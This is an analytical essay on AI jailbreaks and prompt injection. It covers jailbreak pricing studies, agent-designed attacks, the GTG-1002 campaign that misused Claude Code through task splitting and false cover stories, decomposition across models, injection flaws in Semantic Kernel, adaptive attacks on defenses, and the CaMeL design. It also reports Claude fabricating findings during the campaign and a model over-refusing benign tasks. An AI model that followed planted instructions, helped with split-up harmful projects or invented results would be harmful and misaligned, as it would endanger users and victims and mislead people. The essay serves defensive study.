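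Suppose a query costs 10 cents and one combination in 100 works (both numbers are invented). The attacker tests 100 combinations on eight requests each, which takes 800 queries. Confirming the working one on 103 requests takes another 95, since the first eight count toward the 103. If no bad combination passes the first test, the total is 895 queries, or about $90.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost | Estimated cost of finding and confirming one, by field |
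|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 in every field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 in every field |

The gap between the two pairs of models is enormous whichever formula is used, but the familiar claim that Grok and Gemini each broke for under $300 depends on the formula. By the second method, Gemini cost slightly more than $300 even in its weakest field. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives an average of $24 for Grok in the cyber field, while the second method gives $206. FAR.AI also writes there that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field. Its own technical report contradicts this, because neither random search nor the expert found a universal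 jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Expertise made attacks much more likely to be universal. On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. The red-teamer mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found, and hadn't tailored the attacks to either model.

The $14,000 figure for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, it is 95% certain that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work, and FAR.AI converts this into a minimum cost. The bound is the same for both models, so it can't show which one is harder to break. It also applies only to fixed attacks of the kinds in FAR.AI's collection. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Davies and colleagues used that kind of attack to break an earlier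 Claude model's classifiers with $330 worth of queries. An attacker with a better method could pay much less than $14,000.

FAR.AI also presents its collection of attacks as a minimum standard that developers can meet with defences already in use elsewhere, so the companies with the most developed defences were likely to do well. FAR.AI had also helped to red-team Anthropic's classifiers, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. But an outside security vendor, F5 (2026), published a similar ranking, with Claude Fable 5 first for security among the models on its August list and Grok 4.5 last.

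FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone build a weapon. It also tested the models only in chat, without tools, so its prices don't cover harmful tool calls or the programming projects in which other models wrote what they had refused in chat. The prices are useful mainly for comparing models. Strong classifiers on Claude don't protect Gemini, and an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job.

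### When agents design the attacks

Developing a new attack has usually taken expert labour, which a price per query doesn't include. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents did that work. The agents started with more than 30 published attack programs, a way to score new ones and a limited computing budget. They then wrote, tested and revised their own programs, largely without human help.

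One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for use as a filter. The best agent-designed attack got it to pass 80% of 40 harmful requests as safe, compared with 48% for the best existing method. A second, independent run reached 75%. The other target was a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best agent-designed attack on that model succeeded in 100% of 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method, even though the agents had developed the attack on unrelated models.

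Most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing methods, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did much worse when they started with only one of those methods. This makes the result less impressive as science, but it should hardly reassure defenders, because the existing methods are public.

The agents reduced the labour of inventing an attack, which was the expensive part of the UK AISI work. But the experiment doesn't show what it would now cost to break Claude or GPT. The attacks need full access to the target's internal workings, which anyone has with an open-weight model but only the provider has with a hosted one. Fooling a filter also doesn't guarantee a useful answer from the model behind it. If agents can invent attacks using only a hosted model's replies, attacks that took months of expert work could be developed for the price of running the agents. *Claudini* recommends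 such automated attacks as a minimum test for any new defence. A fixed collection of attacks like FAR.AI's is cheaper to run and makes models easier to compare, but developers can eventually learn to block everything in it.

### Why cyber requests are harder to filter

Anthropic designed its early classifiers for weapons such as nerve agents and pathogens. Biologists ask legitimate questions about dangerous microbes, but few people need instructions for making one deadlier. In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same code as attackers. A company that wants to know whether a flaw in its network is serious may have to write a program that exploits it, and an attacker could use the same program unchanged.

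Biology seems to be better protected in practice. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that UK AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. In FAR.AI's random search, biology was the only field in which Grok and Gemini had no universal jailbreak. These comparisons don't prove that dual use is the reason. Davies attributes safety improvements mainly to how much engineering work developers put in, and they may have worked harder on biology.

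Anthropic divides cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories. It blocks uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. It also expects to block "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Security professionals do this work every day, and their requests differ from a criminal's in who is asking and with whose permission. The text of a request can't establish either. Anthropic intends to keep blocking such work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

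Fable's classifiers block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use" requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but allow many others. They should block benign work, such as fixing known flaws and analysing malware, only by mistake. Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The larger margin catches more attacks but also blocks more of defenders' legitimate work.

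An overall false-refusal rate can hide how often a filter blocks legitimate security work. In the earlier example, the filter wrongly flagged 10,000 of 10 million requests, or 0.1%. Suppose that 1% of all requests concern security and that all the false flags fall on them. The filter then wrongly blocks one in ten security requests, while everybody else sees no errors. Developers should report false refusals separately for security work.

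Anthropic wants Fable to help find ordinary flaws but not those that other widely available models would miss. A classifier therefore has to sort requests by how hard the flaw is to find as well as by topic, and the right answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

### Rating a jailbreak

A price shows how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not how much harm it makes possible. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber misuse. It resembles CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

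- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and models. A 3 means that the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards.
- Capability scope measures how many kinds of attack it works for. A 0 means one specific action or target, and a 3 means at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign.
- Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert has to steer the model throughout and 3 if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.
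- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes special access or a great deal of computing, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain carries the most weight and limits how high or low the final rating can go. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may score 0 for capability gain, because criminals already sell that service. The Forum stresses that a 0 doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

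FAR.AI's prices mostly indicate how easy a jailbreak is to find. The framework would give a $58 jailbreak a low rating if it gave an attacker nothing new. A jailbreak that took months to find could still be serious if it let Claude discover flaws that no other model can.

Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July. It illustrated the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone knew of it would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

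This is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if one company sells a capable model with weak safeguards, that model becomes part of the baseline, and jailbreaks of other companies' models score lower on capability gain. The ratings could then fall while attackers' abilities grow. Separate figures for attackers' total abilities would reveal this.

People who find jailbreaks also need somewhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks professionally. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The Forum is taking comments on its framework until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft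 in the meantime.

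## An espionage campaign split into ordinary tasks

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project if every exchange in it looks harmless. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be a project of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

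### What Claude did

The attackers first built a program that divided an intrusion into small technical jobs, handed them to copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude worked mostly with freely available security tools. A person chose each target, and Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. Once a person had approved the break-in, Claude collected credentials, worked out which systems they opened, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People also approved the use of the credentials and decided which data to keep. Claude documented every stage, so the group could resume an operation after a break or pass it to someone else.

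Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands per second in its public summary, then corrected it the next day.

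The group got past Claude's training by giving Claude jobs that looked routine in isolation and by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic's full report describes the lie as the key, while the summary puts more emphasis on splitting up the work. The two tactics probably reinforced each other, since Claude had less reason to question a small job and the cover story explained anything that still looked suspicious. The models in the Copilot study also complied when they had a plausible reason. The GTG-1002 campaign is good evidence that the combination works on a commercial agent, but it can't show how far the group would have got by splitting the work without lying.

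Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. So Anthropic caught the group through a pattern across many requests, after checks on single requests had failed, but not before some break-ins had succeeded. It has since improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and started working on ways to detect attacks sooner when they are spread across many requests.

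Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle is accidental and will shrink as models become more reliable.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

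Several security specialists were unimpressed. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. He also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Nobody else can use those indicators to check Anthropic's account. The news site BleepingComputer got no answer to its technical questions, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident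 Database.

The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein pointed to overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and to the choice of targets. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose. When SC Media examined the report, no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, noted that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American product when they could build something in private, and speculated that they wanted to be seen.

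The 80% to 90% figure deserves the most caution. It appears to leave out the framework, which people built and Klein called the hardest part of the system. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, noted that outsiders don't know which tasks Claude sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well. Security scanners have run thousands of operations without supervision for decades. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation wasn't fully automatic, though he thought it would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

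These criticisms cast more doubt on the claim that hacking has entered a new era than on the case's value as evidence about guardrails. Even if Claude did only half of the work, it still helped people it should have refused to help.

### Why each piece passes

Suppose that a service forbids the making of birthday cards. A user opens four separate conversations and asks for four small programs:

- one that reads names and dates from a spreadsheet
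- one that picks out the rows with tomorrow's date
- one that puts a name in the middle of a decorated page
- one that sends a page to the printer at eight in the morning

Together, the programs print birthday cards for everyone in the office. But a library could use the second program to send reminders about books, and a school could use the third to make certificates. A service that judged one request at a time could stop the cards only by refusing to compare dates.

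A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because the purpose is in the user's plan for combining the requests and doesn't appear in any of them. Security requests are often ambiguous even when whole, and splitting them removes what little context they had.

The attacker needs every piece, which helps the defender somewhat. If a filter has an independent 20% chance of blocking each piece, all four get through only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). But if the attacker can try each piece twice, that rises to 85% ((1 − 0.2²)⁴). A filter that refused a fifth of all requests to compare dates would also make the system useless to everybody else.

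### Combining a strong model with a weak one

If part of a task is harmful however the attacker words it, the attacker can give that part to a different model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this by pairing Anthropic's Claude 3 models, which usually refused harmful requests, with weaker open-weight models, which usually didn't. The Claude models did the difficult but harmless part of the task, and the weaker models did the rest, which was harmful but easy.

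One experiment had 300 tasks, each calling for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Working alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded because it refused, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most about 3% of the time because it wasn't capable enough. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the work but giving every part to the same model hardly helped, so the gain came from combining the two models.

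The jump from 3% to 43% was the largest gain. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded on 25% of the same tasks alone and 31% with Claude's help. On a separate set of 130 hacking scripts, its success rate rose from 11% to 22%. Another model, GPT-4, graded the programs, and Jones and colleagues admit that some of them struggled to judge correctness without GPT-4's help. Grading errors could hardly explain the largest gain, but the smaller ones are less certain.

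Better refusal training wouldn't have prevented any of this, because Claude wrote nothing harmful. The experiments used models that are now far out of date, but later work found the same weakness in stronger ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) uses 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split up the questions and assembled GPT-5's answers, the score rose to between 45% and 51%, depending on the method, compared with 19% for the best jailbreak tested.

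This test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, while a guess is sometimes right, so the rise from 1.3% exaggerates the benefit to the attacker. The weak model's own score, which was close to guessing, is a fairer baseline. Splitting also had no clear advantage over jailbreaks on models that were easier to jailbreak. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best jailbreak scored 89% and the best splitting method scored 82%. Splitting becomes more attractive to attackers as guardrails against direct requests improve.

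In these experiments the attacker still needed the strong model for each new task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on a guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight chemical weapons tasks. They measured the result as the share of the gap that the training closed:

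(score after training − score before) / (strong model's score − score before)

Training closed about 39% of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without effective safeguards. If the open-weight model scored 2 before training and the stronger model scored 7 (invented numbers), closing 40% of the gap would raise the open-weight model's score to 4. Training on openly harmful answers worked better, so Claude's guardrails did limit the gain. Kaunismaa and colleagues graded the answers with a model, which agreed with human experts 88% of the time on which of two answers was better. Nobody tested the procedures in a laboratory. But once the training is finished, the attacker no longer needs the guarded model, so its provider can't monitor what the attacker does next.

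### What open-weight models change

A company that hosts a model can monitor it, add classifiers, ban users and withdraw it, but none of these measures work on a copy running on someone else's computer. Refusal training comes with the copy, but whoever has the copy can train it further until it stops refusing. Kaunismaa and colleagues didn't have to do this, because other people had already published non-refusing versions of the models they used.

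A hosted model's refusal therefore stops an attacker only from doing what no open-weight model can do. The further open-weight models lag behind, the more a refusal prevents. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI has also cited outside data that put the lag in general capabilities at four to eight months.

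The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The upper end comes from simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps in sequence that UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because there were only a few. They also had no defenders. A long run on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

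Anthropic released Opus 4.5 about two months after it detected GTG-1002. Judging by these tests, an attacker in mid-2026 could download a model at least comparable to the hosted models available during the campaign, and run it where Anthropic couldn't see it. Tests on undefended networks don't prove that the model could carry out a real campaign, but I expect the next such group to have less reason to use Claude.

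Open-weight models could fall further behind again. In April 2026, UK AISI measured some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, in the hosted models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

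Tamper resistance, the attempt to make safeguards that survive when someone alters the model, might make refusals in open-weight models more useful, but it isn't yet reliable. UK AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse, and finds that no current approach guarantees safety, though several could reduce the risk, especially in combination. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of its tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals without any change to the model. Developers could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but this is difficult in cybersecurity because a model that can repair code has to know a good deal about how code breaks.

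### Judging whole accounts

Companies that host models can still do better than judging each request alone. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old they are, and judges them together. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a large open-weight model as the judge, using this history raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. But an attacker who hid the harmful requests among many harmless ones could make false alarms much more common.

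The monitor also has to identify which requests come from the same person. Suppose four accounts each ask for one of the birthday card programs. They may belong to four strangers, or to one person who will combine the programs at home. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that any rule relying only on what the service can observe must treat the two cases alike if the requests, accounts and times are the same.

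They then tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked to do them in full. The tasks need 365 pieces, about four each, and the test included 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A policy could block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks within those limits. In an easier setting, two policies limited the attack success rate to 9% and 0% on the first attempt, but one retry raised both to about 99%.

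One policy used exact information about what each request would contribute to a forbidden task. It stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the harmless requests for the same pieces of the task. This would also be hard to see in an overall false-refusal rate. If 1% of all harmless requests were for such pieces and the policy blocked no other harmless requests, the overall rate would be only 0.22%.

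Sun and colleagues used artificial tasks and traffic, so the percentages don't predict what a real service would experience. Their attacker can also get new, unconnected accounts at any time. Real accounts may require a phone number or payment card, and attackers make mistakes that link their accounts. Anthropic did find GTG-1002's accounts, helped by the group's rate of several requests per second. A group that sent fewer requests and kept its accounts better separated would be harder to catch.

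Account-level monitoring also reduces users' privacy. The service has to keep and examine old conversations, most of them from people who have done nothing wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to delete them quickly. The service can also misjudge an account shared by many people, because their unrelated requests may look like parts of one plan.

### Verified access

A provider can instead ask users to prove who they are before it allows sensitive work. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels for people who can show that they are defenders. IT Brief New Zealand reports that members can use advanced models for authorised defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real.

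According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must show government identification and go through the kind of customer screening that banks use for trusted access. Since 1 September 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which ties the login to a physical device. Anyone without one goes back to standard access. The passkey makes it harder to steal a trusted member's account, but it doesn't stop members from misusing their own.

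Verification would have made GTG-1002's lie harder to sustain, since the group would have needed supporting documents, though a government could probably supply them. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form for organisations that it doesn't expect the extra checks to prevent all misuse. The checks also do little to stop attackers from splitting up a task, because an attacker with an ordinary account can still ask for every piece that ordinary accounts allow. They would help more if they covered all accounts, since the provider could then connect one person's requests much more reliably. But everyone would then have to show identification to use a chatbot, which seems a lot to ask for a measure that attackers can avoid by using open-weight models.

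For now the burden falls on security professionals. OpenAI has tightened restrictions on some organisations and countries it considers high-risk, so a legitimate researcher may be unable to join the programme because of where they live. Under the programme's terms, customers other than some government bodies must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses their access in breach of the rules, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A large security company can insure itself against that, but a freelance researcher might reasonably decide to use an open-weight model instead.

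## Instructions hidden in data, and the CaMeL design

Identity checks may stop some users who lie about who they are, but they don't protect an honest user whose agent opens a stranger's email containing instructions. If the agent follows those instructions, the stranger can use every file, account and password the user has given the agent.

### One stream of text

Before a language model runs, software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any text from the agent's tools into one long sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but these are tokens too. The model gives the user's words more weight than a web page's only because developers trained it to, and its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will. Any sentence in the sequence can affect what the model writes next.

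Databases once had much the same problem. Some websites inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command where the site expected a name. Programmers mostly solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but a language model has only one input. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace prompt injection to this lack of separation. They also tried another remedy from databases, stripping out punctuation that might pass for structure. On one common data format this stopped nearly all their attacks, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths, and models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

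The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. Later that year, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* showed that text typed by a user could override a developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Greshake and colleagues, extended the attack to material that the model retrieves, so the attacker no longer needed access to the conversation. In one of their tests, a search assistant built on GPT-4 read an instruction hidden in the middle of a full Wikipedia article.

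### When injected text runs as code

Injection does more damage if an agent's software turns the model's output into code. In May, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws of this kind that it had already fixed in Semantic Kernel, its open-source toolkit for building agents.

One flaw was in a search function. If a user asked an AI travel agent built with the toolkit for hotels in Paris, the model passed "Paris" to the search function, which inserted it into a line of Python and ran the line. An injected instruction could make the model pass code instead of a city, and the computer running the agent would execute it. Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this danger and checked each line against a list of forbidden terms, but Python has so many ways of doing the same thing that Microsoft's researchers got past the list. With a single prompt, they opened the machine's calculator, a standard,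 harmless way to show that an attacker could have run harmful code.

The official record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affected only agents that used this search function with its default settings. The fix relies mainly on a list of permitted operations, which is much easier to get right than a list of every dangerous one.

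The other flaw let an attacker copy files out of a sandbox. Semantic Kernel could run a model's code in an isolated environment in the cloud, and had a function for copying files from there to the computer running the agent. The developers had accidentally listed this function among the tools the model could call, and it accepted any destination. An injected instruction could therefore make the model copy a harmful program to a place where the computer would later run it. The attacker didn't have to break the sandbox, because a trusted tool outside it would do the copying. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check on where the function can write.

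In both cases the model turned text into tool calls, as it normally does. Microsoft concludes that developers should treat any value a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Updating the toolkit doesn't undo an earlier break-in, so Microsoft published searches that customers can run to look for signs of one.

### Attackers who adapt

Most tests of defences against prompt injection use the benchmark AgentDojo, which simulates an office's email, calendar and files, a bank account, a travel booking service and a workplace chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes the original version, which has 97 harmless tasks and 629 security test cases. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while the attacker wants it to send the user's calendar to an outside server. The attacker's instructions appear where an outsider could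 plausibly put them, such as in the body of an email.

After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on a language model as the judge. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts a version that has 35 attack goals. Pairing each task with every attack goal in the same setting gives 949 cases (40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7).

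AgentDojo comes with fixed attacks, and a defence can block those without stopping an attacker who knows how the defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, using attackers who adapt. Their software wrote an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the most promising attempts to write the next ones. They also held a competition with over 500 human attackers. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero.

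Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted and which is not, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against both. MetaSecAlign is instead a model trained to resist injections. Attacks on it had a reported success rate of 2%, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96%.

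They also got past three detectors, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many real ones. MELON instead runs the agent twice, the second time without the user's request, to see whether it makes the same tool calls. If it does, the data probably caused them. Attackers beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% when they knew.

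Nasr and colleagues gave their attack software plenty of computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker usually can't see. They were testing whether the defences could be broken, and they didn't estimate what an attack would cost. Human attackers had less information, but they succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Five of the paper's authors had helped to design CaMeL, a competing kind of defence, but they checked the successful attacks by hand, and it is hard to see how a preference for CaMeL could make an injection work. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a cheap way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

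### Frontier models and false data

Newer models resist AgentDojo's fixed attacks much better on their own. Choi and colleagues tested 935 of these attacks against GPT-5.2 with no added defence and found a success rate of 0.2%. Peters-Gill and colleagues split each AgentDojo task among several cooperating agents and attacked five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused many of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

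Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, since attacks in large adaptive tests have succeeded against every frontier model tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for each target. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defence, and PIGuard reduced that to zero. The new attacks raised it to 8.2% with PIGuard still in place. PIGuard also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

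Choi and colleagues tested injections that imitate the facts an agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment or what an earlier tool call returned, but contain no instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time on the same GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all the planted instructions. A detector that caught 326 of the 935 ordinary injections caught none of the 108 false-data attacks.

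Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one case, an agent approved a harmful change to a project because planted text falsely indicated that the agent had already inspected the code. The agents asked the user before acting, but the reasoning they showed was based on the same false data. All three developers acknowledged the reports. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions doesn't help much against this attack, because the agent is still doing what its user asked.

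### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, assumes that injections will sometimes fool a model and limits what a fooled model can do. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It develops an idea that Willison published in 2023, which is to divide an agent between two models. The planner decides what to do but never sees untrusted data. The reader sees untrusted data but has no tools. (The technical names are "privileged" and "quarantined" models.)

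Suppose a user writes "send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting". The planner receives this request and a description of the available tools, and writes a program roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = open_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
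```

The planner can write the program without identifying the document Bob wants. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes, passes them to the reader with each question, and stores the answers without showing them to the planner.

Suppose someone has added a line to the notes telling AI agents to email the payroll to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this line also chooses the next action. In CaMeL, the line may affect the reader's output, but the reader can't send anything, and the planner finished the program before the notes were opened. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one.

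The planted line can still corrupt the answers. The reader might give the outside address as Bob's and "payroll" as the title, and the program would then email the payroll to the attacker without departing from the plan. To prevent this, the interpreter also tracks where every value came from. A simplified version needs only two labels: "untrusted" for anything an outsider could have influenced, and "secret" for anything private. Each new value gets all the labels of the values that went into it:

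labels(result) = labels(first input) ∪ labels(second input) ∪ …

Other people can edit the notes, so the notes are untrusted, and so are the address and title taken from them. The document is secret because it comes from the user's private files, and untrusted because the title used to select it is untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy, which is a rule written in code. The policy for email might forbid sending a secret document to an untrusted address unless the person at that address has permission to open it. The attacker's address isn't on the payroll's access list, so the interpreter blocks the email. If the reader returns Bob's real address and Bob has access to the document, the email goes out. CaMeL's real labels are more detailed than the two used here, and record a value's sources and who may read it.

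But Bob probably asked for the document because he can't open it, so the policy would also block the honest request, and the agent would have to ask the user. The question would at least be clear, since it would name the file and the address. However, Claude Code's users approved nearly all the prompts they saw, so a policy that requires frequent approval may not protect anyone for long.

### What CaMeL costs and what it stops

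Debenedetti and colleagues initially reported that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, a figure that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) repeats. Their revised paper reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, and that one counted only because the agent quoted a hotel review containing the words the benchmark was searching for.

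Independent tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. It completed 67% of the runs with one model and 71% with the other when its policies were off, and 37.5% with each model when they were on. With only 16 tasks, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points, but Choi and colleagues got a similar result on 96 tasks. Their GPT-5.2 agent completed 86.5% of the tasks with no defense and 36.5% under CaMeL's strictest setting.

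CaMeL lowers task completion partly because the model plans without seeing tool outputs and partly because the policies block some data transfers. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of this blind planning by running CaMeL without policies on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, where several agents share the work. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers first had to document the format of every output. Better models should continue to reduce the loss from blind planning, but they will do less about the loss from policies, which block the same transfers however well the model plans.

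Garby and colleagues also separated the attacks that planning stops from those that need a policy. In 97 of the 144 pairings of banking tasks and attacks, the attacker needs a tool that the user's task would never call. For example, a program that summarises recent payments has no step for sending money, so an injection can't use it to steal money. In the other 47, the program already has the step that the attacker wants. Even with the policies off, only 5 of 622 completed attacks succeeded, and none of 588 did with the policies on.

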